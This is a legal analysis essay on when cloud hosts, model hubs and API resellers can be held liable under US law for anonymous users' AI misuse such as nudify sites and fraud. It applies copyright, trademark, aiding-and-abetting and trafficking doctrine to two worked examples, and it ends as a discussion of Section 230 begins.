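# Secondary liability of cloud hosts, model hubs and API resellers for harmful uses of AI

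## Who stands between an AI model and an anonymous user, and what is secondary liability?

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. Victims usually pursue it because the person who committed the wrong, called the direct wrongdoer, can't be found or can't pay. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Justice Thomas observed that pursuing file-sharers one by one does little against large-scale music piracy. Record companies had therefore sued Cox, which sold the file-sharers their internet connections. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but the Court ruled for Cox.

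Misuse of AI can put victims in a similar position. Someone might anonymously make a fake nude of a colleague or have a chatbot write letters for a fraud. Several companies stand between that person and the model, and they are identifiable and often have money. When, if ever, should the law hold them liable for the harm?

### From the developer to the user

Few AI services come from a single firm. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents and found links among about 9,700 organizations. They call a firm "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and they call the firm that receives it "downstream". They warn that responsibility and liability fragment when many organizations jointly build and run a system. Their search started from 36 large model makers and could not detect private deals,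 so the map probably misses many of the small websites and apps that matter most for anonymous abuse.

The chain begins with the model developer, which can reach customers in two ways. It can keep a model closed, on machines that it or a partner controls, and charge for requests sent through an API (an interface that lets customers' programs use the model). Or it can release an open-weight model, whose files people can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot disable those files once it has released them.

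People mostly share open-weight models through model hubs, which are websites where users upload and download them. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) examine the hubs Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, which hobbyists, researchers and companies use. A crawl of Hugging Face on 28 February 2026 found 2,669,509 public model repositories, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026).

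Hubs ran into the problem of misuse early. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, to Hugging Face. Visitors could download it with one click or try it on the site. The company's chief executive first offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the demo, but staff later blocked all access. One user objected that a model is a tool. Gorwa and Veale accept that, but add that a model also contains content, since it can reproduce material from its training data. It is therefore unclear whether a hub is more like a distributor of content or a supplier of tools.

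A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, rents out computers on which customers run models or websites. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that many AI developers also rent capacity because data centers cost so much to build, so the same company may serve a leading AI laboratory and a one-person website. A small customer can run an open-weight model on rented servers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) describes this arrangement alongside another, in which Microsoft hosts Mistral's model Mistral Large on Azure and offers it to app makers through an API. The host supplies only a machine in the first arrangement, where the customer decides what runs on it, but also supplies the model in the second. Heim and colleagues exclude services of the second kind from their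 definition of a compute provider. This distinction seems sensible for liability too, because a firm that selects and runs the model is closer to the harm than one that only rents out a machine.

API resellers buy access to a model through an API and sell it on, alone or inside their own apps. According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), they check their customers' credentials, meter their use and pay the upstream provider. OpenRouter, one of the biggest, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a month. Moving between resellers takes little effort, because most AI agents and developer kits let a user change where requests are sent by editing a single setting (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026).

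OpenRouter discloses where it sends requests, but other sellers do not. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls their services "shadow APIs". These sellers provide access using their own credentials, without documenting the route, often to people in countries where the developer offers no service. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17 services the team identified. The team found the services by tracing code published with research papers, so these are the sellers that academics use. Sellers who cater to criminals could well be harder to identify.

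The last two parties are the operator and the end user. The operator is a customer of the infrastructure firms and runs the service that the end user interacts with. The end user, who types the prompt or uploads the photograph, is normally the operator's customer and may never have heard of the cloud host or the reseller.

Several other firms are outside this chain and never handle a model. A content delivery network, or CDN, keeps copies of a website on its own servers to deliver it faster, which also hides where the site is hosted. Domain sellers supply the web address, payment firms collect the money, and large platforms such as Google let visitors sign in with an existing account. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories and cites an audit of 85 "nudify" websites, which turn photographs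 of clothed people into fake nudes. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google provided sign-in for 53. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) counts over 200 nudify services and names GitHub, Visa and Mastercard among the companies whose services supported the trade.

One company can hold several of these positions. Amazon rents out servers, resells other firms' models and makes its own. Its legal exposure therefore depends on which service the wrongdoer used.

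### Two examples

In example A, an anonymous operator runs a nudify site. The operator downloads an open-weight image model from a hub, loads it onto processors rented from a cloud host, puts the site behind a CDN and sells images.

In *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025) studied 20 nudify sites as they stood in August 2024. The average price was $0.64, and none of the sites checked whether the person in the photograph had consented. Four let customers buy credits and generate images without logging in. Several also sold "white-label" APIs, which let a buyer open a new nudify site under another brand, so the operator of the site a victim finds may be renting the entire service from another operator.

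The open-weight part of example A rests on indirect evidence. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people. Most were on Civitai, and together the models had been downloaded just under 15 million times. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identified two openly available families, Stable Diffusion and Wan, as the main open-source models behind nudified images on 4chan. Ding and colleagues point out that the commercial sites advertise their use of generative AI but do not name the model. Some of these sites may not use open-weight models.

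In example B, an app, perhaps a companion chatbot or a writing aid, buys access to a closed model through a reseller and serves users who don't give their names. The developer sells to the reseller and the reseller sells to the app, so the developer's records may identify only the reseller, two steps away from the user. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source programs that resellers can use to pass on requests. By default, none gave each customer a separate credential with the developer, so many people's prompts can arrive under one account. The main difference from example A, where the site exists to do harm, is that the app and the reseller may both be acting in good faith.

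### What "anonymous" covers

People call a user anonymous in at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

An anonymous user is easiest to identify when one firm already holds their name. A customer who paid by card or signed in with a Google account has left a record, and a court order to that firm will often produce it. Twelve of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied offered Google sign-in, so some of the sites' users are easier to identify than they may think.

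Sometimes no single firm can identify the user, but several together could. Suppose someone uses the app in example B to write threats. The developer can match the request to the reseller's account, and the reseller can match it to the app. The app may have kept the user's internet address, which an internet provider can match to a subscriber. If one of the four has deleted its logs, or is in a country that ignores foreign court orders, the trace stops there. Even a complete trace identifies only an account. The Supreme Court noted in *Cox* that a household, coffee shop or college dormitory ordinarily shares one address, and the internet provider cannot tell which person there was responsible.

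Other users pay through a cryptocurrency gateway, skip the login and connect from a shared network to a site that keeps no logs. Gibson and colleagues describe such customers as "practically anonymous from end to end". The researchers visited the sites as customers would and did not try to identify anyone, so the phrase describes what the sites ask for and may overstate how well a user is hidden from a determined investigator. A person who runs an open-weight model at home is even harder to trace, because the prompts never leave the computer. That person needs no cloud host, reseller or CDN, so the only intermediary to sue may be the hub that supplied the files.

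A victim has fewer options when the operator is unknown as well as the user. In example B, the victim can probably identify the company behind the app, sue it, and demand its records. In example A, the victim knows neither the customer who uploaded the photograph nor the person who built a business on it, so the next firms to pursue are the host, the hub and the CDN. However, the operator is seldom unknown to everyone. Cloud hosts hold at least billing information, according to Heim and colleagues, though the name on an invoice can be false or belong to a shell company.

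Finding the wrongdoer may not help the victim either. Lawyers call defendants judgment-proof if they cannot pay damages or are out of a court's reach, such as a teenager without savings or a company in a country that will not enforce the judgment. Better record-keeping by providers would do little for victims in these cases, while a rule that made the provider pay would apply equally whether the wrongdoer was judgment-proof or anonymous.

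### Answering for another's wrong, and for one's own

Direct liability falls on whoever commits the wrong, such as a trader who copies films and sells the copies. The law can extend responsibility to others in several ways. Two of the examples below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

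- Contributory liability falls on someone who helps or encourages a wrong. Courts applied it to an agency that knowingly advertised works that infringed copyright. How much knowledge or intent a plaintiff must prove depends on the field of law, and *Cox* has just raised the bar in copyright.
- Vicarious liability falls on someone who profits directly from a wrong and has the right and ability to stop it, whether or not they knew of it. The owner of an entertainment venue can owe damages for songs that a band performed there without permission.
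- Aiding and abetting means knowingly giving substantial help to another's wrong. Justice Sotomayor's example, in a separate opinion in *Cox*, is a person who gives someone a gun knowing with certainty that the recipient will shoot somebody with it.

Each of these requires a direct wrong, so the provider isn't liable under any of them if the user did nothing unlawful. But a plaintiff can sue the provider without suing the user. The record companies in *Cox* based their case on internet addresses where software had detected illegal copying, and sued only the provider.

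A provider can also be liable for its own fault. The most common ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A company owes that care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as an essay in Lawfare explains, whether or not they have a contract with it. So a woman whose face ends up on a nudify site is not barred from suing the cloud host merely because she never dealt with it. Her claim is still difficult because the general duty covers harm to people's bodies and property, and the law gives more limited protection to reputation and feelings.

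Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* defines products liability as the law on injuries and property damage caused by defective products, and on harm caused by misrepresentations about products. Parts of it are strict, meaning that the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. Strict liability also applies to the use of dynamite, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*.

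A car rental firm illustrates the different grounds for liability. If the clerk hands over the keys knowing that the customer needs a getaway car, the firm may have aided a robbery. If the brakes fail because nobody serviced them, the firm is liable for its own negligence, even if the customer did nothing wrong. Renting to a plainly drunk customer is harder to classify. The customer does the damage, but the firm is at fault for its own carelessness in renting out the car, which the law calls negligent entrustment.

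Many claims against AI providers resemble the case of the drunk customer, which helps explain why plaintiffs often plead both kinds of liability in one complaint. A victim in example A could allege that the cloud host aided the operator, and also that renting processors to an unidentified stranger after repeated complaints was negligent in itself. The first claim depends largely on what the host knew and intended, and the second on what a careful host would have done. For the negligence claim, the victim need not show that the host intended harm, but she must persuade a judge that it had a duty to protect her from someone else's misconduct, which courts are often slow to accept.

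The early AI cases are of limited help here. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, surveys the first injury suits over general-purpose models, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. Both concern users who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Because the user was the victim, the case against the chatbot's maker has to rest on the maker's own conduct. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence fits such models better than products liability or vicarious liability does, and lists storing and transmitting model weights and open-source release among the activities that products liability may not fully cover. Those are the activities of a hub, and of a cloud host in example A.

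## When does US law make a provider answer for what its customers do?

American law has no single test for secondary liability. Copyright law has the most detailed rules, because film studios and record companies have spent more than forty years suing businesses whose products people use to copy their work. Those rules matter for AI abuse partly because whoever takes a photograph normally owns its copyright. A woman whose selfie ends up on a nudify site may therefore have an infringement claim alongside any claim for the humiliation. Judges deciding other kinds of cases also borrow from copyright decisions.

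### Contributory liability in copyright

The Supreme Court first held a supplier liable for contributing to infringement in 1911, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). The Kalem Company had filmed scenes from *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the film to dealers, who supplied it to theaters for showing. The Court held Kalem liable because it had advertised the film for that use. It added that merely knowing a buyer may break the law does not make a seller an accomplice.

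In *Sony* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder. The Court ruled for Sony because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a program to watch later. Ochoa recounts that the justices first voted 5–4 for the studios, but Justice O'Connor then changed sides.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Grokster* (2005). It held that a jury could find Grokster and a second company liable for promoting infringement, even though their file-sharing software had lawful uses and they could not control how people used it after installing it. The companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that closed after losing in court. They had also built no filters, and their advertising income rose with use. The Court cautioned that the lack of filters alone would not have been enough for liability.

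Meanwhile the lower courts applied a broader rule from a 1971 case. A business was liable if it knew of an infringement and "materially contributed" to it. Cox lost at trial under this rule.

The record companies had hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to trace illegal copying to internet addresses. In roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent 163,148 notices to Cox, which had about six million subscribers. Cox warned subscribers, then suspended their accounts, and considered ending a subscriber's service after 13 notices. It ended service for 32 subscribers over infringement and for hundreds of thousands over unpaid bills. The record companies quoted Cox employees who did not want to act on notices because Cox would lose the subscribers' payments. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. The jury awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works,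 and the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory liability.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026. All nine justices agreed on the result, and Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them. A plaintiff must now show that the provider intended people to use its service for infringement, and can do so in only two ways. One is to show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, such as advertising. The other is to show that it sold a service "tailored" to infringement, meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Cox had done neither, since it sold internet access and had discouraged piracy, though half-heartedly.

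Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new rule. In her example, a shop need not fear contributory liability if it sells a connection to a customer who explains that another provider cut him off after years of piracy. She also argued that the rule removes the reason to act on notices. Congress had offered internet providers a safe harbor in 1998 if they adopted a policy of dropping repeat infringers, but a provider that faces no liability doesn't need that protection. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the provision would no longer have any effect.

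Justice Thomas answered that the 1998 statute only creates defenses and never made anyone liable. This is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't address her point about incentives, which is strongest for companies that sell internet access. Ochoa expects companies that host material to keep removing it after notice, because they still face other forms of copyright liability that don't require proof of intent.

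Ochoa also thinks the majority overlooked a difference between products and services. Sony sold a recorder and had nothing more to do with the buyer, whereas a service provider keeps dealing with its customer and can stop when it learns what the customer is doing. AI providers fall on both sides of this line, but *Cox* applies the same test to both. A hub resembles Sony once someone has downloaded a model, because it cannot take the files back. A cloud host resembles Cox, though it rents to a particular site and can often find out what that site sells.

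Trial judges have begun to decide questions that *Cox* left open. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026), a law firm's review, describes two early decisions, both of which took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer had sent more than 100 takedown notices and Twitter allegedly did nothing. Six days after *Cox*, the judge let the claims proceed, reasoning that the company Cox had at least tried to discourage piracy. This is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion, which rejected liability based only on knowledge and a failure to do enough. But Rub, in *The Cox Shock*, predicts more decisions of this kind, because the Court takes up secondary copyright liability only about once every twenty years and lower courts shape the law in between.

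The other early decision, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, is closer to AI infrastructure. NVIDIA sells a toolkit for building language models, which has lawful uses. The authors who sued focused on scripts within the toolkit that allegedly served only to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. The judge accepted that the scripts, considered separately, might be "tailored to infringement". A cloud host or hub could face the same argument about a single feature. However, NVIDIA had allegedly written the scripts itself, while a hub mostly carries models that its users made.

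### Vicarious liability and metered fees

The record companies also claimed vicarious liability, which did not require them to prove what Cox knew or intended. The claim failed because they could not show that Cox profited directly from the infringement. The Fourth Circuit observed that Cox charged a flat monthly fee and would have earned the same if every subscriber had stopped infringing. The companies pointed out that file-sharing made up 13% of Cox's traffic, and that subscribers with 20 or more notices paid higher fees for their heavier data use. The court was not persuaded, because people also buy fast connections to watch films legally and play games. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the case, so the Fourth Circuit's ruling on it stands.

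AI infrastructure seldom has a flat price. Cloud hosts commonly charge for processor time, and API resellers charge for tokens. The host of the nudify site in example A would lose income if the site stopped making images, so it could not repeat Cox's best argument, that it earned the same flat fee whether or not its customers infringed. But the Fourth Circuit also looked for evidence that customers had joined Cox, or paid it more, because they could infringe. A host charges the same hourly rate for processing whatever the customer makes.

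Metered fees would therefore help a plaintiff most when a customer's whole business is unlawful, because all the host's income from that customer comes from unlawful activity. They would help less in example B, where the app may have thousands of honest users. The plaintiff would have to separate the tokens used for threats or fraud from the rest, much as the record companies had to separate piracy from gaming.

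The other requirement, the right and ability to supervise the infringer, is easier to meet. According to Ochoa, most courts consider it met if the defendant can cut off the infringer's access, which both cloud hosts and resellers can do. A hub can delete a model's page but cannot delete the copies people already have. Judges may still decide that a supplier is too remote to be liable. In 2007, the Ninth Circuit held, two to one, that credit-card companies were neither contributorily nor vicariously liable for processing payments to allegedly infringing websites.

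Ochoa and Rub both expect copyright owners to rely more on vicarious liability after *Cox*. The doctrine will be less useful to victims of other wrongs. It began with employers and others who act through someone else, and copyright courts have extended it far beyond that. In an ordinary fraud or harassment case, the plaintiff would usually have to show a relationship closer to employment, and a host does not employ its customers.

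### Aiding and abetting

For those wrongs, aiding and abetting is the more natural claim. The leading recent case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The plaintiffs alleged that social media companies had helped the terrorist group ISIS carry out an attack by knowingly hosting its propaganda, promoting it through their algorithms, and doing too little to remove it. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies. It held that a defendant is liable only if it consciously and culpably took part in a wrong so as to help it succeed. The Court found that the companies had given ISIS no special treatment and that the connection between their general services and the attack was too weak.

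The Court applied the same reasoning in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were selling to drug cartels. But the makers sold to dealers through distributors, and Mexico did not plausibly allege that the makers knew which dealers were responsible. As Justice Sotomayor explained in *Cox*, a plaintiff who cannot point to particular unlawful transactions must show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", which is a high bar.

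She left one way for knowledge to count as intent. The law sometimes treats a person who is substantially certain of a result and goes ahead anyway as having intended it. Suppose the cloud host in example A receives a detailed complaint, opens the site, sees that it sells only fake nudes and keeps renting to it. The host knows which customer is doing the harm and can expect more of it, which is considerably more than Cox knew about its subscribers.

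The host would reply that it treats this customer like any other. The Supreme Court has said that routine activity that occasionally assists a crime is unlikely to count as aiding and abetting. The victim's case would be stronger if the host had given the operator extra help, such as helping it avoid complaints or return under a new account name. Without such evidence, the claim is uncertain but far from hopeless.

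*Taamneh* arose under a federal anti-terrorism statute, while most claims over fraud, harassment or sexual deepfakes rest on state law. State courts can define aiding and abetting for themselves, but many may follow the Supreme Court's test because it draws on the common law, the judge-made rules that state courts also use.

### Suppliers that courts have held to account

Akanoc, an American web host, lost a case in which Louis Vuitton sued it for contributing to both trademark and copyright infringement. Akanoc rented server space to Chinese retailers that sold counterfeit Louis Vuitton goods, and it apparently ignored numerous takedown notices (Goldman, 2011, *Ninth Circuit Upholds Web Host's Liability for Counterfeiting Retailers*). The trademark claim required proof that Akanoc knew or had reason to know what its customers were doing. Under an earlier Ninth Circuit case, Louis Vuitton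 also had to show "direct control and monitoring" of the means of infringement (quoted in Goldman, *Web Host Faces Potential Contributory Trademark Liability*).

Akanoc argued that the means of infringement were its customers' websites, not its hosting. The court replied that websites cannot exist without servers, and that Akanoc controlled the "master switch". The cloud host in example A would have trouble escaping this reasoning, because it could switch off the nudify site just as Akanoc could switch off its customers' shops.

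The jury awarded more than $32 million, which the appeals court reduced to $10.5 million for the trademarks and $300,000 for the copyrights, according to Justia's *Louis Vuitton Malletier, S.A. v. Akanoc Solutions, Inc., et al* (2011). *Cox* undermines the copyright part of the ruling, which treated renting out server space as a material contribution. But *Cox* did not mention the trademark test, and the trademark claim accounted for nearly all the money.

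That test comes from *Inwood* (1982), in which the Supreme Court said that a supplier is liable if it induces trademark infringement or keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. The second part is close to the rule the Court has now rejected for copyright. Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* that this part will probably have to change, because both rules are judge-made and place similar burdens on intermediaries. The Supreme Court also said in 1984 that the trademark test was narrower than the copyright test, but since *Cox* it has been the broader of the two.

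Ochoa finds the question more open. Copyright and trademark law rest on different parts of the Constitution, which gives lower courts a reason to keep the tests separate, and he expects appeals courts to disagree. Bernstein and colleagues accept that the Supreme Court may have to overrule *Inwood* to completely end liability for knowing about infringement and failing to act. For now, a host that ignores a specific trademark complaint still takes a serious risk. This helps a bank whose logo appears on AI-generated phishing sites, but does little for the victim of a nudify site.

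Sex trafficking law goes further, because Congress wrote supplier liability into the statute. The Seventh Circuit (2023) explained in *G.G. v. Salesforce* that since 2008 victims have been able to sue anyone who "knowingly benefits" from participating in a venture that it "knew or should have known" was involved in trafficking. A trafficker advertised G.G. on Backpage, a classified-ads site, after she ran away from home at 13. Salesforce sold business software to Backpage.

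According to Justia's *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2023), the complaint alleged that Salesforce gave Backpage advice and custom-tailored software. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Seventh Circuit revived it, rejecting the arguments that Salesforce had to know about G.G. in particular and that trafficking had to be the venture's main business. Techdirt's *Appeals Court* criticized the ruling for exposing to liability a company that had nothing to do with the crime itself. Four Seventh Circuit judges voted to rehear the case. One of them, Judge Scudder, accepted that G.G. had stated a claim but thought the opinion's language was too broad.

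In a later ruling, Salesforce again failed to escape the claims. The judge found that it had "knowingly benefited" because it earned $1.4 million from Backpage. The rulings against Salesforce allowed the case to continue but did not order the company to pay. In *Salesforce Still Can't Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims*, Goldman worries that many ordinary vendors could now be liable for standard services and would have to judge whether a customer's business is lawful. He adds that courts at the time had consistently found Backpage not liable for other people's advertisements.

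The custom work and advice distinguish Salesforce from a cloud host whose customers sign up online and never speak to anyone. A host that gives a large customer its own account manager would be a closer match. The statute covers only trafficking, so someone who loses money to an AI-written fraud cannot use its "should have known" standard.

### Suppliers to suppliers

Salesforce supplied Backpage, which carried the trafficker's advertisement. Goldman calls this "tertiary" liability, and much of the AI supply chain has the same structure.

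A recent example is *Doe v. Cloudflare*, which a federal court in California decided on June 23, 2026. The facts come from Goldman's *Cloudflare Defeats Lawsuit Over Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) on Facebook*. After a breakup, a woman's former fiancé created fake Facebook profiles of her and uploaded her intimate pictures. She asked Facebook to remove them and later had the local sheriff's office serve a search warrant on the company. She then sued Cloudflare, which delivered Facebook's content, alleging that the images stayed on Cloudflare's network for months after her request. Cloudflare supplied Facebook, which in turn supplied the fiancé, the alleged wrongdoer.

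The plaintiff lost because of Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from many claims over content that others provide. She had argued that Cloudflare could not remove individual images and therefore made no decisions as a publisher. The judge held that Section 230 covers the spreading of content regardless. Because the case ended there, it gives little guidance on how much help from a remote supplier would be enough for liability if Section 230 did not apply.

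Goldman notes that the plaintiff probably owned the copyright in the selfies she had sent to her fiancé, and that Section 230 does not block copyright claims. She did not bring a copyright claim, and it would have been difficult after *Cox* because a content delivery network has many lawful uses.

Other courts have addressed remoteness more directly. In *Akanoc*, the jury also found against MSG, a company that leased equipment to the web host. The trial judge set that verdict aside, and the Ninth Circuit agreed, because Louis Vuitton had not shown that MSG had reasonable means to withdraw its services from the counterfeiters. Mexico faced a similar obstacle in *Smith & Wesson* because the gun makers did not control the distributors.

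Whether an AI provider is a secondary or a tertiary defendant can depend on who committed the wrong. In example A, the operator arguably did, because its site produced the fake nude and sold it. If so, the cloud host supplied the wrongdoer directly, as Akanoc did. The operator would prefer to say that the customer who uploaded the photograph alone committed the wrong and the site was merely a tool. On that view the host supplied a supplier, as MSG did, although the host can still turn the site off and MSG had no such control. A victim should therefore plead the operator's own conduct wherever possible.

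In example B, the app's user sends the threat or the fraudulent letter. The app supplied the user and the reseller supplied the app, so the reseller is a tertiary defendant and the developer is one step further removed. The reseller would be a secondary defendant only if the app itself did something unlawful.

### What changes when nobody can name the wrongdoer

A plaintiff who cannot name the wrongdoer must still prove the wrong. In some cases, such as a fake nude, this is fairly easy because the image is evidence and the victim can testify that she did not consent. Fraud is harder to prove because it depends on what the sender knew and intended, which the messages may not show.

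Anonymity has a larger effect on what the provider can be said to have known. It was decisive for Justice Sotomayor in *Cox*. Several people can share one connection, so she considered it unreasonable to infer that Cox meant to help a person it could not identify. Users were even harder to identify where Cox sold access to smaller internet providers with thousands of users of their own.

The reseller in example B is like those smaller providers, and the developer behind it is like Cox. Both may know that someone is misusing the model without knowing who. If the reseller sends all its customers' prompts through one credential, the developer cannot tell which app a prompt came from. A complaint to the developer would then show only that a user of one of the apps had done harm.

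In Example A, by contrast, the cloud host knows which account runs the nudify site, even if the name on file is false and the payment was in cryptocurrency. Everything the site sells is part of the harm, so the host knows what another month of hosting will support without knowing the operator's real name. The argument that helped Cox is therefore much weaker for a host whose anonymous customer is the site's operator than for a company whose customer is a large group of people.

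Bernstein and colleagues show that trademark courts disagree about how specific the knowledge must be. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) the Second Circuit required knowledge of particular counterfeit listings or sellers. The Tenth Circuit later said that a defendant need not know the infringer's identity if it can stop the practice without affecting legitimate business. Courts have also held flea markets and landlords liable for counterfeiting they knew was widespread. In one landlord case, a jury could find it reasonable to expect the landlord to walk past 130 booths to look for counterfeits.

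A provider might choose not to find out what its customers are doing. Under the doctrine of "willful blindness", the law treats someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Second Circuit applied this doctrine to a landlord that had not identified the vendor selling fake watches. Carelessness or even recklessness does not qualify, so a host that never checks its customers is probably safe from this argument. Bernstein and colleagues also doubt that willful blindness could satisfy *Cox*, since avoiding knowledge is different from intending the infringement.

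Customers' anonymity hardly matters under the other copyright tests. A company that advertises its servers to pirates has shown its intent whether or not it knows their names, and vicarious liability does not require knowledge.

### How far *Cox* reaches, and the two examples

*Cox* is a copyright ruling, and its main reason applies best to federal statutes. Justice Thomas wrote that Congress usually says so when it wants secondary liability, and that the Court was reluctant to add more where the Copyright Act is silent. A state court deciding a harassment or fraud claim applies rules that judges developed, so it need not limit itself to the two routes to liability in *Cox*.

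Courts are nevertheless citing the ruling outside copyright law. In *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026), a patent case, the Supreme Court cited it in holding that inducement requires affirmative steps, but added that clear but implicit encouragement can be enough. In July, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., mentioned *Cox* when dismissing a trademark claim against a commercial landlord, without deciding whether it applied. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann (2026) can imagine lawyers citing *Cox* in disputes over "errant AI actors". The Congressional Research Service expects similar questions when people use generative AI to produce infringing work.

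A victim who persuades a judge that *Cox* does not apply would gain less than it might seem, because the next test is normally aiding and abetting, and Justice Sotomayor also ruled for Cox under that test. The victim would gain most where the provider has received a specific complaint about a customer whose whole business is unlawful, because that knowledge might be enough for aiding and abetting even though it is insufficient under *Cox*.

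The table shows how the tests apply to both examples, leaving aside the safe harbors. Example A has no API reseller unless the site rents its generator from another operator. Example B has no hub, and a cloud host there would be at least as remote from the misuse as the reseller. The copyright and trademark rows apply only if the misuse infringes a copyright or trademark, which it often will not. Neither example involves trafficking.

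| Test | Cloud host in example A | Model hub in example A | API reseller in example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright liability: inducement or a tailored service | Unlikely, since rented processors have many lawful uses. Advertising to infringers would change this. | Unlikely for the hub as a whole. A feature that the hub built only for infringement could be a problem. | Unlikely for general model access. Marketing it as a way to infringe would change this. |
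| Vicarious copyright liability: direct profit and ability to supervise | Plausible. The host can close the account, and metered fees rise with the site's output. | Weak where downloads are free, and the hub cannot recall copies. | Uncertain. The reseller can cut off the app, but most of its income may come from lawful use. |
| Aiding and abetting: conscious, culpable help | Weak before a complaint. Plausible if the host confirms what the site does and keeps serving it, especially with extra help. | Weak, because the hub seldom knows what a downloader will do. | Weak, because the reseller knows the app but usually not the user. |
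| Trademark: continued supply to someone the provider knows or has reason to know is infringing | Strong after a specific complaint, as in *Akanoc*, unless courts extend *Cox*. | Possible if the uploaded model itself infringes and the hub ignores complaints. Weak for what downloaders do later. | Possible if a complaint identifies an infringing app. Weak if only an unknown user infringes. |

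## Do the safe harbors cover cloud hosts, model hubs and API resellers?

A safe harbor may still protect a provider that would lose under one of these tests. Safe harbors are rules that shield providers from liability, often on conditions such as removing material after notice. In the United States, Section 230 covers most claims outside intellectual property, and Section 512 of the Copyright Act covers copyright. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers all kinds of illegal content. Lawmakers designed all three for companies that carry or store other people's material, and it isn't obvious how they apply when a company's own model generates the material.

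### Why Congress protected services that moderate

Under ordinary defamation law, a newspaper that prints a libel is liable as though it had written it, while a library or newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024) describes how two courts applied this distinction to early online services. In 1991, a federal judge compared CompuServe to a newsstand because it had no editorial control over the forum at issue. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge treated Prodigy as a publisher. Prodigy used screening software and "Board Leaders" to remove offensive messages, and the judge regarded this as editorial control. A service could therefore increase its liability by moderating its boards.

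Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden drafted Section 230 to reverse that result, and Congress enacted it in 1996. Courts soon read it more broadly. In the leading case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unidentified person posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home phone number. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to AOL, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one replaced it. He argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like a newsstand, and so became liable once it knew about the posts.

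The Fourth Circuit rejected that argument, and most other appeals courts have adopted its reasoning, although Brannon and Holmes see signs of a retreat in some recent cases. Under *Zeran*, a victim who cannot find her harasser usually cannot recover damages from the online service either, even if she told it about the harassment.

### The three questions and the exceptions

Courts ask three questions under Section 230:

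1. Does the defendant provide or use an "interactive computer service"?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information?
3. Did someone else provide that information?

The defendant is protected only if all three answers are yes. The first answer is easily yes for most AI infrastructure, because the definition includes any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Courts have applied it to internet providers, web hosts and Facebook. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, think it almost certainly covers a model offered through an API but may not cover one that runs offline on the user's device.

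Section 230 blocks most claims that a service should have removed a user's post, because deciding whether to publish or withdraw a post is a publisher's job. It may not block claims about the company's own product design. The highest court of Massachusetts unanimously accepted that argument in the state's case against Meta over Instagram, according to Mass Law Blog.

Section 230 also has an exception for federal criminal law, so prosecutors can charge a host that knowingly distributes sexual images of children. Courts have generally limited this exception to prosecutions, so victims usually can't use it to sue for damages. Another exception covers certain sex trafficking claims, like those against Salesforce.

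The intellectual property exception is the one most likely to help the victim of a fake nude, because it allows a copyright claim over a selfie. She might also rely on her right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's likeness, but that claim may depend on where she sues. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, has held that the exception includes state law, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has held that it doesn't.

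### Is AI output someone else's content?

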